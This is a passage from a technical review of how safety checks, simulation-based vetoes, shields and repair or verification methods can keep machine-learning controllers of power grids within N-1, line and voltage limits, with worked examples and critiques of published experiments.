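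Exceptions also make individual decisions harder to follow. Suppose rule 212 relaxes the voltage limit during an overload and rule 240 suspends rule 212 during a storm. An engineer who reads only the voltage rule can get the wrong answer, and the word "voltage" doesn't appear in rule 240.

Power engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they began building expert systems. These programs applied if-then rules taken from specialists to diagnose faults, sort alarms and plan the restoration of supply. One rule's conclusion could trigger other rules, so changing one might alter seemingly unrelated advice. The rules also needed regular maintenance, and many of the systems never got beyond prototypes. Campos and colleagues mention expert systems among the methods researchers have tried for planning switching sequences, and argue that fixed rules adapt poorly when the network's layout changes.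 A check is simpler than an expert system because it only has to detect bad outcomes, not find the right action in every situation.

Some newer designs also train the rules. *Adaptive Neuro-Symbolic Intelligence Framework for Interpretable Real-Time Decision Making in Smart Grids* (Alsaadi, Mohsin and Almaalie, 2026) gives the example of a rule that starts cooling a transformer above a critical temperature, whatever the neural network has predicted. The rule is easy to read, but the system also uses reinforcement learning to adjust rule weights and decision thresholds. If training can change a threshold, an engineer can't tell from reading the rule when it will apply, and the check is no longer written entirely by people. The system was evaluated on a dataset, not on a live grid.

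### Remedial action schemes in live operation

Remedial action schemes are the longest-running live example of pre-programmed decisions about whole networks. They act without an operator, and they start actions, whereas a check only permits or refuses them. For example, most of the schemes on the link between Alberta and British Columbia disconnect tie lines after outages on the British Columbian side, according to *Major WECC Remedial Action Schemes (RAS)* (2026), a table from Alberta's grid operator, AESO.

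The schemes are popular because they are usually cheaper than new lines and quicker to build. NERC's regions reported 462 of them in 2011, including 192 in the area of the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), which covers western North America. Slides from a September 2017 webinar held by WIRAB, an advisory body for the same region, give a western total of about 279 (WIRAB 2017, from a reposted copy).

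Each scheme may be simple, but NERC warned that they could interact in unintended ways. Vaiman and colleagues describe two schemes that worsened a September 2011 blackout in the American Southwest, which cut off 2.7 million customers. One worked as designed to protect a transformer on what had been the only connection between two networks, but the companies had since built a second connection without updating the scheme. The other was supposed to separate five lines after a prolonged overload, but its designers had not coordinated it properly with the protection of a nearby nuclear plant, and the plant's generators tripped as well. An engineer could have read either scheme without finding a mistake, because the faults lay in how the schemes fitted the rest of the network.

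NERC's *PRC-012-2* requires owners to submit a remedial action scheme for outside review before they introduce it, change what it does or retire it. The federal energy regulator, FERC, approved the standard in its *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017), and it became enforceable in January 2021, according to WECC's *Western Interconnection RAS Review*. A utility could apply the same procedure to a rule-based check, but the Southwest blackout suggests that changes to the network around the check should also trigger a review.

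The best published failure figures are for ordinary protection, such as the relays that isolate a faulty line. A misoperation occurs when protection acts when it should not, fails to act or acts too slowly. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) gives a rate of 4.55% of all operations, the lowest in five years. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* gives a 2024 rate of nearly 6% for the Midwest. The Texas rate rose in 2025, and Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* lists human error as the main cause of misoperations. A study by ORNL, a US national laboratory, found that most reported misoperations are unnecessary trips. These trips are the closest equivalent to a check vetoing a harmless proposal.

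In WECC's breakdown of 214 misoperations in 2024, 88 came from incorrect settings, up from 55 the year before. Logic errors caused 6 and design errors 10. All 104 of these errors occurred in microprocessor relays, though WECC thinks this is probably because such relays are now so common. If wrong values are also far more common than wrong logic in rule-based checks, an auditor who studies the rules but not the table of limits will miss most of the errors.

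These figures provide little information about remedial action schemes, which resemble a large set of interacting rules more closely than a single relay does. NERC's *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction*, the standard that requires companies to investigate misoperations, excludes these schemes. An earlier version, *Reliability Standards-PRC-004-3*, gave "their inherent complexities" as the reason for leaving them out.

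## Checking a proposed action by simulating the network

A check can apply some rules by looking up the breaker named in the proposal, for example to confirm that it is on the allow-list or to count its operations over the past hour. But a proposal such as "open line 12" doesn't include the resulting flows or voltages, which depend on the demand, the generation and the position of every other switch at that moment. The same action may be harmless at night but overload another line at six in the evening. To test a limit on loading or voltage, the check must first calculate the state of the network after the action.

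### From proposal to verdict

The full calculation has six steps:

1. Copy the current state of the network, including the position of every switch, the output of every generator and the demand at every point.
2. Apply the proposed action to the copy.
3. Solve the power flow for the changed copy.
4. Compare the flow on every line and the voltage at every point with their limits.
5. Remove one element, such as a line, solve and compare again, then restore it and move on to the next until every single loss has had its turn.
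6. Accept the proposal if all the results are within the limits. Otherwise, veto it.

For example, three equal lines might together carry 180 megawatts from a power station to a city, with 60 megawatts on each line and a limit of 100 per line. If the model proposes opening one line, the other two would carry 90 megawatts each, so the proposal passes step 4. In step 5 the check removes one of those two, which puts all 180 megawatts on the remaining line, above its limit. The action breaks the N-1 rule, so the check rejects it.

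The network met the N-1 rule before the proposal, because losing one of the three lines would have left 90 megawatts on each of the other two. The rule allows that state after an accident, but the utility may not enter it by choice, because losing another line would then cause an overload. The check would accept the same action at a time of day when the city needed only 95 megawatts, since a single line could carry all of it.

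Engineers have a shortcut for step 5. In a linear approximation of the power flow, the flow on line i after the loss of line k is

fᵢ′ = fᵢ + dᵢₖ × fₖ,

where fᵢ and fₖ are the flows before the loss and dᵢₖ is the share of line k's flow that moves to line i. With three equal lines the share is one half, and the formula gives 60 + ½ × 60 = 90 megawatts. With two lines it is 1, which gives 90 + 90 = 180. Once a program knows the shares, each loss takes only one multiplication and one addition per remaining line. However, a switching action changes the shares, so the program has to recalculate them for every layout that the model proposes.

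The power flow solver starts from a guess and improves it step by step, but it may never converge on a solution. This can mean that the network is unable to deliver the power demanded, or only that the guess was poor. Example code in *Simulator*, a page of Grid2Op's documentation, runs the N-1 loop above for lines and treats a failure to converge as a failed test. This is the cautious choice, because a program that only checks for loadings above 1 would miss the failure if the solver returned no loadings.

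The check must also confirm that every customer still has a supply. If an action cuts a town off, the lines that used to feed it carry nothing, and the loadings on the rest of the network may look better than before.

### Grid2Op and the L2RPN competitions

Much of the research on simulated checks uses Grid2Op, which RTE, the French transmission operator, built with Coreso, a centre that coordinates grid security across several European countries. According to *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulation usually covers several days in five-minute steps, and the controller chooses an action at each step. Every substation has two busbars, the conductors to which lines, generators and customers connect. Each element can connect to either busbar, so a substation with ten elements has up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, arrangements.

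Grid2Op became the common test bed through Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions held from 2019 to 2023. The first used a small grid with 14 substations. Later rounds added larger grids, sudden attacks on lines and growing shares of renewable energy. According to a participant's account, Artelys' *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024), entrants in 2023 could see the present flow on every line and the expected state of the grid over the next hour. A check in that competition could therefore cover up to 12 steps ahead.

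In the first L2RPN competition, in 2019, controllers simulated the few actions that their neural networks ranked highest before acting (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026, *Learning to Run Power Networks*). The 2019 entries also introduced a loading threshold below which the controller takes no action, and all later L2RPN solutions have used one.

The controller in *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* won both tracks of a 2020 round. Its neural network proposes 100 switching actions. The controller simulates each one, discards those that break a constraint and picks the remaining action that gives the lowest maximum loading. The number of proposals determines how much the final choice depends on the network rather than the simulation.

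Zetto and colleagues simulate whole sequences of actions. Their controller is modelled on AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, and it searches a tree of possible futures whenever a line passes 98% of its limit. The search tries an action, runs the simulated grid until a line is again near its limit, and then tries another, with at most 250 simulations per decision. On the 14-substation grid, the best version kept the grid running for an average of 7,937 of 8,064 steps, or 98.43% of four weeks. A strong controller trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, kept it running for 7,403 steps, and with no action it ran for 847. The figures for the two trained controllers are averages of the best performance in each of four training runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance.

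In a separate comparison, Zetto and colleagues found that the search did almost as well without guidance from the trained network, peaking at 7,220 steps compared with 7,250. They suggest that the "intelligence" in grid control may lie more in the search and in rules based on physics than in what the controller has learned. The competition results support this suggestion, since expert systems without reinforcement learning reached the top three several times. If they are right, the simulation accounts for much of these controllers' performance as well as their safety, and a fault in it would damage both.

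### Shields in reinforcement learning

In the controllers above, the simulation helps to choose the action, whereas a shield only blocks unsafe ones. One shield design simulates every available action at every decision and removes the unsafe ones before the controller chooses. Another simulates only the action the controller has chosen. Malik uses the second design, which needs much less computation but leaves the system without an action when the chosen action fails the test.

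Using the shield during training can also affect what the controller learns. If the controller proposes an action that would black out the grid, the shield may substitute doing nothing, which prevents the blackout. If the training program credits that result to the original proposal, the controller learns to keep proposing the dangerous action and relies on the shield to block it. The designer can avoid this by recording the action the system carried out instead of the one proposed, or by deducting some reward for every veto.

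The 2020 winner trained its neural network with the simulator's filter in place, so the network learned to supply lists from which the filter could pick a good action. The usual training method calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would affect the result, which isn't possible when the simulator chooses the action. Instead, the training program made many random changes to the weights, ran each version on the simulated grid and moved the weights towards those of the versions that scored higher.

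A simulation can also screen the training data. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to correct poor switching decisions in the controller's record of past experience. The power flow simulator must validate each correction before the system stores it for training. This keeps physically impossible corrections out of the training data, but it does not stop the trained controller from proposing a bad action later.

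### Malik's experiment

Malik ran controllers with and without a shield for up to 200 steps. In the hierarchical controller, the upper level proposes a change to the grid's layout and the lower level decides whether to carry it out.

| Malik's test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus grid, normal conditions, 30 runs | Plain | 164.3 | 0.92 | not given |
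| | Plain with check | 187.6 | 0.89 | not given |
| | Random actions with check | 102.1 | 0.96 | not given |
| 14-bus grid, forced line outages, 20 runs | Plain | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Plain with check | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Hierarchical with check | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Plain | 200.0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Check only | 200.0 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Hierarchical, no check | 200.0 | 0.98 | 0 |
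| | Hierarchical with check | 200.0 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The outage test gives the best evidence for the check, but the average peak loading stayed above the limit because a veto cannot remove an existing overload and may prolong it. The check compares the result of a proposed action with the limit, but not with the result of doing nothing. For example, if an outage pushes a line to 1.10 and the model proposes an action that would lower it to 1.02, the check vetoes the action because 1.02 is still above the threshold of 0.98. The controller then does nothing, and the line stays at 1.10 until it disconnects.

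The check could avoid this mistake by also simulating what happens if the controller does nothing, and accepting any action that either satisfies the limit or leaves the worst line less loaded than doing nothing would. The check would still depend on the model to propose a useful action. Malik's controller can only open a line or do nothing, so it cannot close the line that the outage opened or reduce a generator's output.

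That restriction comes from the manuscript's appendix, but the main text lists reconnections, changes in generation and other switching among the available actions. The manuscript also describes what follows a veto inconsistently, as a search for the nearest safe action in one passage, a "conservative fallback action" in another, and no action in the appendix. The threshold is 1.0 in the main text and 0.98 in the appendix. These details could easily change the result of 158 steps, so another researcher could not reproduce it from the description alone.

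The hierarchical controller's success is hard to explain for a similar reason. As described in the appendix, it is almost the same as a plain controller with a check, yet it lasted 200 steps instead of 158. The manuscript doesn't isolate the cause.

The test also lacks a controller that never acts, for comparison. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, ran one 100 times on the same 14-bus grid, without forced outages, for up to 6,048 steps. It survived at least 1,087 steps in half of those runs. Malik's runs stop after 200 steps (less than 17 hours), yet the plain controller lasted only 164 steps on average under normal conditions. A controller that can open lines but not close them may do worse than no controller, since each line it opens removes a path for the power.

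Under normal conditions, runs with random actions lasted only about 102 steps, although each action had to pass the one-step check. The average peak loading in those runs was 0.96, so at least some of them probably ended for a reason other than an overload. For example, an opened line may have cut off a customer. Malik's categories for how a run ended include "unknown termination", and the manuscript does not break these runs down by category.

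On the large grid, the versions can't be told apart by survival, and their peak loadings are similar, except that the hierarchical controller without a check came close to the limit. The size of the grid is also uncertain. Malik gives it 59 lines in one place and 118 buses in another, but 59 lines can connect at most 60 buses. The numbers of lines and customers match those of the 36-substation grid from the 2020 competition.

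These samples are all small. A controller that survives 20 out of 20 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Malik's default was five runs, and the large-grid comparison lists no different number. Five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

### How far ahead to look

A check that simulates one step covers the next five minutes. An action may leave the most heavily loaded line at 0.95 of its limit while evening demand is rising and flows grow by 2% per step. The line's loading then reaches 0.97, 0.99 and 1.01 over the next three steps, so it overloads 15 minutes after the action passed the check. Malik acknowledges this weakness and suggests a longer simulation to catch delayed overloads.

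*Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* notes that the existing control-room workflow also evaluates solutions for a single moment, leaving the operator to work out their later consequences. An automatic check that copies this workflow without the operator does not assess those consequences.

Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* describes several ways to extend the test. The program can simulate the action, then simulate doing nothing for as long as the grid survives, and count the steps. It can also raise demand and generation in stages, from 1% to 10%, until a line overloads, or simulate the action together with the loss of a chosen line. A simple check accepts both an action that works with up to 6% extra demand and one that fails at 1%, but raising demand in stages shows the operator that the first is preferable.

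A longer simulation needs a forecast, and Grid2Op warns that poor forecasts are unlikely to give useful results. It also needs rules for events that a single-step simulation can leave out. The separate simulator that Grid2Op provides for such studies does not disconnect overloaded lines, drain batteries or enforce the waiting time before a controller may switch the same line again. A chain of simulated steps could therefore show a line carrying 130% of its limit for an hour, when the test environment would have disconnected it after three steps. A check that uses this simulator should stop at the first overload or apply the missing rules itself. In one version of Grid2Op, the function that simulates an action also does not check whether the action is legal.

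Looking further ahead does not always make the check better. If the check assumes that the controller will do nothing after the proposed action, it will veto some actions that a small correction half an hour later would have made safe. Forecast errors also grow with time, causing more wrongful vetoes and missed overloads. The check could search for later corrections, but the number of possibilities rises quickly. Zetto and colleagues' controller has 203 possible actions on the smallest grid, including doing nothing, which gives 41,209 sequences of two actions and more than eight million of three.

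### Full and approximate power flow

The computing time depends on how many power flows the check has to solve. For a grid with 59 lines, one proposal takes up to 60, one with all the remaining lines in service and up to 59 with one line lost. Extending the test to an hour ahead multiplies this by 12, to 720, which takes about seven seconds at an assumed 10 milliseconds each. That is acceptable for one proposal, but checking 100 would take 12 minutes, most of the 15 minutes that Grid2Op allows before an overloaded line disconnects. The power flows are independent, so the utility can spread them over many processors.

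A faster method is the linear approximation, which engineers call DC power flow even though the grid runs on alternating current. It assumes that all voltages are at their nominal value and ignores losses and reactive power, the power that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Reactive power still takes up capacity on a line. If a line with a limit of 100 megavolt-amperes carries 90 megawatts of useful power and 50 megavars of reactive power, its loading is

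√(90² + 50²) / 100 = 1.03.

The linear method gives 0.90, so the check accepts a proposal that would cause an overload. The method also can't test voltage limits, because it assumes the voltages instead of calculating them. A utility can still use it to discard obviously bad proposals, provided that it checks the rest with the full calculation before accepting any.

Researchers have also trained neural networks to predict the result of the simulation. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, trained one to estimate the maximum loading after each possible action and used the estimates to shorten the list of actions their controller considers. On a grid with 36 substations, a program that simulated every candidate action took an average of 184 milliseconds per step. The controller with the learned estimates took 0.92 milliseconds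 and earned 94.6% of that program's reward.

The method did less well on a harder grid with 118 substations and deliberate attacks on the lines. Dogoulis and Cordy's controller survived an average of 435 steps out of about 2,000, compared with 113 for a plain PPO controller and 718 for a version of the agent that won the 2023 competition. That agent took two and a half times as long per step. Each grid had only five test runs.

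A learned estimate is useful for ranking actions, but it would itself need checking if it were used as the final check. Grid2Op lets users replace the solver inside its simulator with a machine-learning model, and the rule "reject if any loading is above 1" would look the same afterwards, so it is easy to miss that the final check now relies on a learned estimate.

### Measuring the check

Survival time is the usual score in Grid2Op, but it describes the whole system and can hide dangerous moments. Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a small decision tree, a readable series of yes-or-no tests, to imitate a PPO controller. The tree completed 59 of 100 three-week runs, compared with 37 for the controller. In one completed run, the tree briefly pushed a line above 1.2 times its limit, but the run still counted as a success because Grid2Op tolerates short overloads. Dmitruka and Freivalds conclude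 that a real deployment would need strict action filters and tests for the loss of equipment.

Zhang and colleagues count violations directly, as the share of lines above their limit and the share of points with a voltage outside the permitted range. These figures would have included the brief overload but not its severity, because a line at 1.01 times its limit counts the same as one at 1.80 times. A useful report therefore also gives the peak loading and its duration.

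The check's performance needs separate measures. The veto rate, the share of proposals the check rejects, is the easiest to record and to misread. In Malik's outage test, the check vetoed the plain controller about once every seven steps and the hierarchical one about once every 800. A low rate can mean that the controller has learned safe behaviour, as Malik concludes, but it can also mean that the controller rarely proposes an action or that the check accepts everything.

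To interpret the rate, an engineer needs to know how often each verdict was wrong:

wrongful veto rate = harmless proposals vetoed / all harmless proposals

missed hazard rate = harmful proposals accepted / all harmful proposals

Malik reports neither wrongful vetoes nor missed hazards. A researcher can estimate both in a simulator by copying the grid at each decision. After a veto, the researcher runs the rejected action in one copy and its replacement in another. If the rejected action stays within every limit for the next hour, the veto was probably wrongful. After an acceptance, the researcher repeats the test with the full power flow, the loss of each component in turn and a longer look-ahead, and counts any proposal that fails as a missed hazard.

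The second test has to be stricter than the check. In the three-line example, a check without the N-1 rule accepts the opening, and a review that applies the same rules will accept it too. A utility also can't try rejected actions on a live network to see what would have happened, so it has to use simulation to estimate wrongful vetoes. If the simulator contains wrong network data, the estimate will also be wrong.

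Harmful proposals may be too rare in ordinary operation to measure how often a check misses them. A check has to stop about 300 harmful proposals in a row to show that it misses fewer than 1%, according to the rule of thumb for trials without a failure. Researchers can generate harmful proposals by simulating outages and high demand, but the result applies only to the hazards they thought to include.

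The remaining measure is delay, which an average can understate. Dogoulis and Cordy's average of 0.92 milliseconds includes calm steps in which their controller has no decision to make, so a decision during an overload takes longer. A utility needs to know the longest delay under stress, when many lines are near their limits and the solver may need more attempts to converge. If the calculation misses the deadline, the system has to treat the proposal as vetoed, which counts as a wrongful veto if the action would have been safe.

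## Repairing a proposal that breaks a limit

A line is either open or closed, so a check can only accept or veto a proposal to switch it. Generator output is continuous, so a check can also correct a proposal. If a model proposes 66 megawatts for a generator that can produce only 65, the system can lower the figure to 65 and keep most of the plan. But total output has to match demand, so a change to one generator usually requires a change to another.

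### Optimal power flow

Optimal power flow is the search for the generator outputs that meet demand at the lowest cost while respecting every limit. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the outputs and c₁, c₂ and so on the costs per megawatt-hour, the problem is to

minimise c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + …

subject to the power flow equations and the limits on generators, voltages and lines. The full version uses the alternating-current (AC) equations. Operators often use the linear DC approximation instead, because the AC problem is slow to solve on a large grid.

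A conventional solver starts again whenever demand changes and typically takes a few seconds, which is fast enough for one dispatch but not for a study of many possible futures. *End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch* (Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2023) estimates that a real-time risk assessment would require solving hundreds of thousands of dispatch problems within seconds, about 100,000 times faster than solvers allow. A trained neural network can estimate each answer in a single pass.

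The estimates tend to break limits because the cheapest dispatch usually lies on some of them. Cheap generators run at full output and the best lines carry all they can, so a small error in the wrong direction is a violation. Average accuracy does not reveal these violations. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared learned methods on simulated grids with 30, 118 and 300 buses. On the largest grid, with the DC model, a simple linear regression came within 0.003% of the optimal cost but still violated the grid's limits. Too much output at one generator and too little at another can cancel out in the total cost while overloading a line between them.

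### The nearest feasible dispatch

The standard repair changes the proposal as little as possible. Write x̂ for the proposed outputs and F for the feasible set, which contains every combination of outputs that satisfies the limits. The repaired proposal is

x* = the x in F that minimises ‖x − x̂‖²,

where ‖x − x̂‖² is the sum of the squared changes. Engineers call this projection.

Suppose demand is 100 megawatts. Generator 1 costs $20 per megawatt-hour and can produce up to 65 megawatts, while generator 2 costs $40 and can produce up to 100. The model proposes 50 megawatts from generator 1 and 45 from generator 2, which is 5 short of demand. If one generator covers the whole shortfall, the sum of the squared changes is 5² = 25. If each covers half, the sum is 2.5² + 2.5² = 12.5, the smallest possible value. The repaired dispatch of 52.5 and 47.5 megawatts costs 52.5 × 20 + 47.5 × 40 = $2,950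 an hour.

The cheapest feasible dispatch is 65 and 35, at $2,700. The repair meets the limits, but the utility pays 9% more than necessary because the formula doesn't include prices. A designer could add them, but a repair that minimised cost alone would solve the original optimal power flow problem, making the neural network unnecessary.

The cost of a repair depends on the proposal. If the model had proposed 64 and 31, an equal split of the shortfall would have put generator 1 at 66.5, above its maximum of 65. The nearest feasible pair would then have been 65 and 35, which is also the cheapest.

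The result also depends on how the designer measures distance. *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer* (2026) mentions a method that minimises the sum of the absolute changes instead of the sum of their squares. In the example, every way of dividing the 5 megawatts is then equally far from the original proposal, so the program can choose the cheapest, 55 and 45 megawatts, at $2,900.

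A utility can calculate the most it could be overpaying without solving the full problem. Meeting demand would cost $4,000 an hour at $40 per megawatt, and generator 1 can save at most $20 on each of 65 megawatts. No dispatch can cost less than 4,000 − 1,300 = $2,700, so the repaired one is at most $250 too expensive. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) uses one neural network to predict the dispatch and another for the dual problem, whose solutions provide lower bounds of this kind. The study tested the pair within a hybrid solver on simulated grids of up to 9,241 buses.

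### Projection after prediction

The simplest approach is to train the neural network first and project its output afterwards. Liu and colleagues tried this with the DC model on the 300-bus grid. Projection removed the violations to within numerical precision, but it raised the average cost gap from 0.019% to 0.564% and the computing time from 0.5 to 11.3 milliseconds per case. In experiments by Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, a conventional solver took 12.1 milliseconds to find the optimal dispatch on a grid of the same size. The comparison is rough because the computers and the exact problems differed, but it suggests that projection can use up most of the time the neural network saves.

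Projection helped more under unfamiliar conditions. Liu and colleagues trained their models on ordinary demand on the 118-bus grid and tested them under heavy demand with different operating limits. A plain neural network's prediction error rose from 0.7% to 78%. Models trained with penalties for violations did about as badly, because the penalties had used the old limits. Projection kept violations low because the program used the new limits to calculate the repair.

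### Repair layers inside the neural network

A designer can also build the repair into the neural network, so that training takes it into account. *DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) does this in two steps. The neural network predicts some of the quantities, and the program solves the power flow equations for the rest. It then makes a few small adjustments to reduce any remaining violations of the limits while keeping the equations satisfied.

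On a simulated 57-bus grid with the AC model, DC3 came within 0.22% of the solver's cost in 97 of 100 test cases. In the other three, its dispatch cost less than the optimum only because it slightly violated the constraints. DC3 processed the test cases in 0.089 seconds on a graphics processor. The conventional solver would have taken 0.949 seconds even if it could run every case in parallel.

DC3 did less well on larger grids. Chen and his co-authors tested it with the DC model on a 6,470-bus version of the French grid. It balanced supply and demand within tolerance in fewer than 10% of cases, although the imbalance was usually small. DC3 corrects a proposal in a fixed number of small steps, which may end before the violation reaches zero.

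Their own design replaces those steps with a formula. If the proposed outputs add up to less than demand, every generator increases its output by the same fraction of its unused capacity:

η = (demand − total output) / (total capacity − total output).

In the two-generator example, the unused capacities are 15 and 55 megawatts, so η is 5/70. Generator 1 adds 1.07 megawatts and generator 2 adds 3.93. The result costs about $2,979 an hour, slightly more than with projection. But the formula needs only simple arithmetic, and no generator can exceed its maximum as long as total capacity covers demand. On a 30,000-bus grid, the formula took about 6 microseconds and projection about 18 milliseconds.

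Including the repair in training made an even bigger difference. On the same grid, a neural network trained without the repair produced dispatches that cost 7.9% more than the optimum after they were repaired. With the repair formula built into training, the excess was 0.39%. Training with the formula adjusts the network according to the cost of the repaired dispatch. In the example, it would push a proposal of 50 and 45 towards 65 and 35, since that makes the final dispatch cheaper.

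The guarantee covers the balance of total supply and demand, generator limits, and reserves (the spare capacity that generators hold back in case another one fails), but not line limits. The program may overload a line at a penalty of $1,500 per megawatt and still count the result as feasible. American electricity markets treat line limits in a similar way, so this is realistic for a market calculation. But a rule-based check that forbids overloads would reject some of these dispatches.

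### Why alternating current makes repair harder

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The DC model's limits are all linear, so its feasible set is convex and contains exactly one point nearest to any proposal. Standard solvers find that point reliably.

The AC equations multiply voltages together, which makes the feasible set curved. Take a simplified circuit in which a source at nominal voltage supplies a customer over a line with a resistance of 0.1. If all quantities are fractions of their nominal values and the customer's voltage is v, the power that arrives is

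p = v(1 − v) / 0.1.

At a voltage of 1.00 the customer receives no power, and at 0.90 the customer receives a power of 0.90. The average of these two states has a voltage of 0.95 and a power of 0.45. But the equation gives a power of 0.475 at that voltage, so the average of two possible states is impossible here.

A program that repairs an AC dispatch step by step can get stuck where every small change makes the violation worse, even though a feasible dispatch exists elsewhere. A solver searching for the lowest cost can likewise get stuck at a dispatch that is not the cheapest. Afrin and Ardakanian (2026), in *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction*, ran a conventional solver on a 14-bus grid from five starting points and kept the cheapest feasible result. Dispatches from a single starting point cost 13% more on average than that result.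 A published cost gap between an AC method and a solver can therefore look small because the solver did not find the cheapest dispatch.

### Using the prediction with a conventional solver

A utility can also give the prediction to a conventional solver as its starting point. Any feasible answer the solver converges on satisfies the limits in its model, even if the prediction was poor. A good starting point saves time, and with the AC model it can also affect which of several solutions the solver reaches. Donti and colleagues tried this with a plain neural network, but its output was too far from feasible to help.

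A designer can also call the solver only when the prediction fails a test of the limits. Liu and colleagues included such a method for the AC model, but the prediction failed the test in every case, so the solver always ran. On the 30- and 118-bus grids, the method closely matched the reference solutions. On the 300-bus grid, it took 1.55 seconds per case, compared with 0.018 seconds for the neural network and its power flow calculation alone, and the solver failed on 108 of 1,000 cases. All 108 had a feasible dispatch, because the benchmark contains only cases with a known feasible solution.

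*A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (2026) presents a method that starts from a DC solution and uses an embedded optimisation model to find a feasible AC dispatch nearby. The paper reports that the method satisfied every constraint in its AC problem on simulated grids with 118 and 9,241 buses. It recommends using the optimisation model when an ordinary power flow calculation fails to converge.

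Afrin and Ardakanian use repeated power flow calculations instead of a full solver. Their program simulates the proposed generator outputs and voltages and checks whether any limits are broken. If so, it calculates how each control affects the overall violation, adjusts the controls accordingly and simulates again, up to 40 times. Because power and voltage have different units, the program first puts them on a common scale, and the choice of scale influences which controls it changes most.

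They tested this on three neural networks that had learned from ordinary demand only, using 1,000 cases for each of five conditions.

| Afrin and Ardakanian's test, 14-bus grid | Feasible before repair | Feasible after repair | Time with repair | Cost after repair, relative to best of five solver runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepOPF | 46.0% | 100% | 69.6 ms | 1.04 |
| PINN | 21.4% | 100% | 67.8 ms | 1.01 |
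| FSNet | 98.8% | 100% | 64.2 ms | 1.10 |

A single run of the conventional solver took 219.7 milliseconds, so the repaired predictions were still about three times as fast. Before repair, DeepOPF's average combined results from ordinary demand, where all of its dispatches were feasible, with results from extreme weather and light load, where none were.

*FSNet* (2025) already includes a repair, which starts from the prediction and reduces a measure of the violations. This is why its feasibility was high before the extra repair, but its dispatches were also the most expensive. FSNet mathematically guarantees feasibility under certain assumptions about the problem, whereas Afrin and Ardakanian claim no general guarantee for their method. The perfect scores come from one grid with 14 buses, and larger grids may be harder to repair within 40 attempts.

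### Proving the worst case before deployment

A repair corrects one proposal at a time, whereas formal verification examines the neural network before deployment and covers every input within a stated range. Suppose a tiny neural network sets generator 1's output to

max(0, 0.8d − 10)

for a demand d between 60 and 100 megawatts. The output rises with demand, so the worst case is at 100, where the proposal is 70 megawatts, 5 above the generator's maximum. A set of test cases that stopped at 90 would miss this, because the proposal there is only 62.

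Real neural networks combine hundreds of such functions. Each either outputs zero or passes its input on, so an engineer can represent it with an on-off variable. The search for the worst input then becomes a mixed-integer linear program, and solvers for these programs can prove that no worse case exists. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) introduced this approach to power systems in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*. Their neural networks classified grid states as safe or unsafe, partly according to the N-1 rule, but did not choose a dispatch.

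Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, then applied it to dispatch on grids of up to 300 buses. The provable worst cases were up to ten times as bad as those conventional methods found, and they lay at the edges of the training range. Training on a wider range of demand than the utility expects made these worst cases less severe.

The search takes too long for large neural networks. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses an upper bound on the worst violation, which is faster to calculate but may be too high. The network is trained with a penalty on this bound. On a 793-bus grid, this reduced the bound for voltage violations from 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times. The largest violation in 5,000 test cases was 0.05, so the true worst case is between 0.05 and 0.35. Even a violation of 0.05 is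 as large as the entire deviation that a typical rule allows on either side of nominal. The method did better on a 57-bus grid, where it proved that no line would exceed its limit.

The proof also depends on what the neural network predicts. Giraud and colleagues could verify all the limits only for a version that predicts the voltage at every bus. On the 793-bus grid, this version was about 60,000 times as fast as a conventional solver. But after training with the worst-case penalty, the active power its voltages implied at individual loads differed from the actual demand by about 15% on average. A version that predicts only generator settings and then runs a power flow meets demand exactly, but it was only 140 times as fast as the solver, and the method can't verify the resulting line flows.

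Giraud and colleagues note that a utility can easily cut generator settings back to their limits. In the small example, that would reduce generator 1 from 70 to 65 megawatts, but another generator would have to supply the missing 5. A proof for the original proposal does not show that the lines can carry this new dispatch.

### What "guaranteed feasibility" covers

A guarantee of feasibility is only as strong as the list of limits and the model behind it.

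| Method | What it secures | Model | Includes the N-1 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, repair formula | Total supply and demand, generator limits, reserves; line limits only penalised | DC | No |
| Liu and colleagues, projection | Supply and demand, generator and line limits | DC | No |
| Donti and colleagues, DC3 | Power flow equations; reduces other violations without a guarantee for AC | AC | No |
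| *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* | All constraints in its AC problem, in reported tests | AC | Not shown |
| Afrin and Ardakanian, repeated power flow | No guarantee; tests all limits before accepting a repair | AC | No |
| Giraud and colleagues, verification | Upper bounds on violations for demand at 60–100% of nominal | AC | No |

A DC guarantee does not carry over to the real grid, since the DC model leaves out voltage limits and reactive power.

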